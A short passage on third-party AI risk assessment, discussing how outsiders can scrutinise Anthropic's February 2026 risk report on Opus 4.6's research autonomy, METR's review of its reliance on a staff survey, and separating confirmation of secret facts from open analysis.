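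Readers can question an argument even when they have only its outline, as Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 shows. The company judged the risk low largely because its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher there. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of Anthropic's tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Without knowing how Opus 4.6 works, anyone can ask whether 16 employees are enough, or whether they had a reason to underrate the model.

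*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and questions whether the same group should always do both. When a strategic argument relies on a secret, it is natural to have a vetted reviewer confirm the secret facts and leave the analysis to everyone. Ines's reviewer would confirm the tenfold saving, and her critics could then argue about how much the saving should change her forecast.
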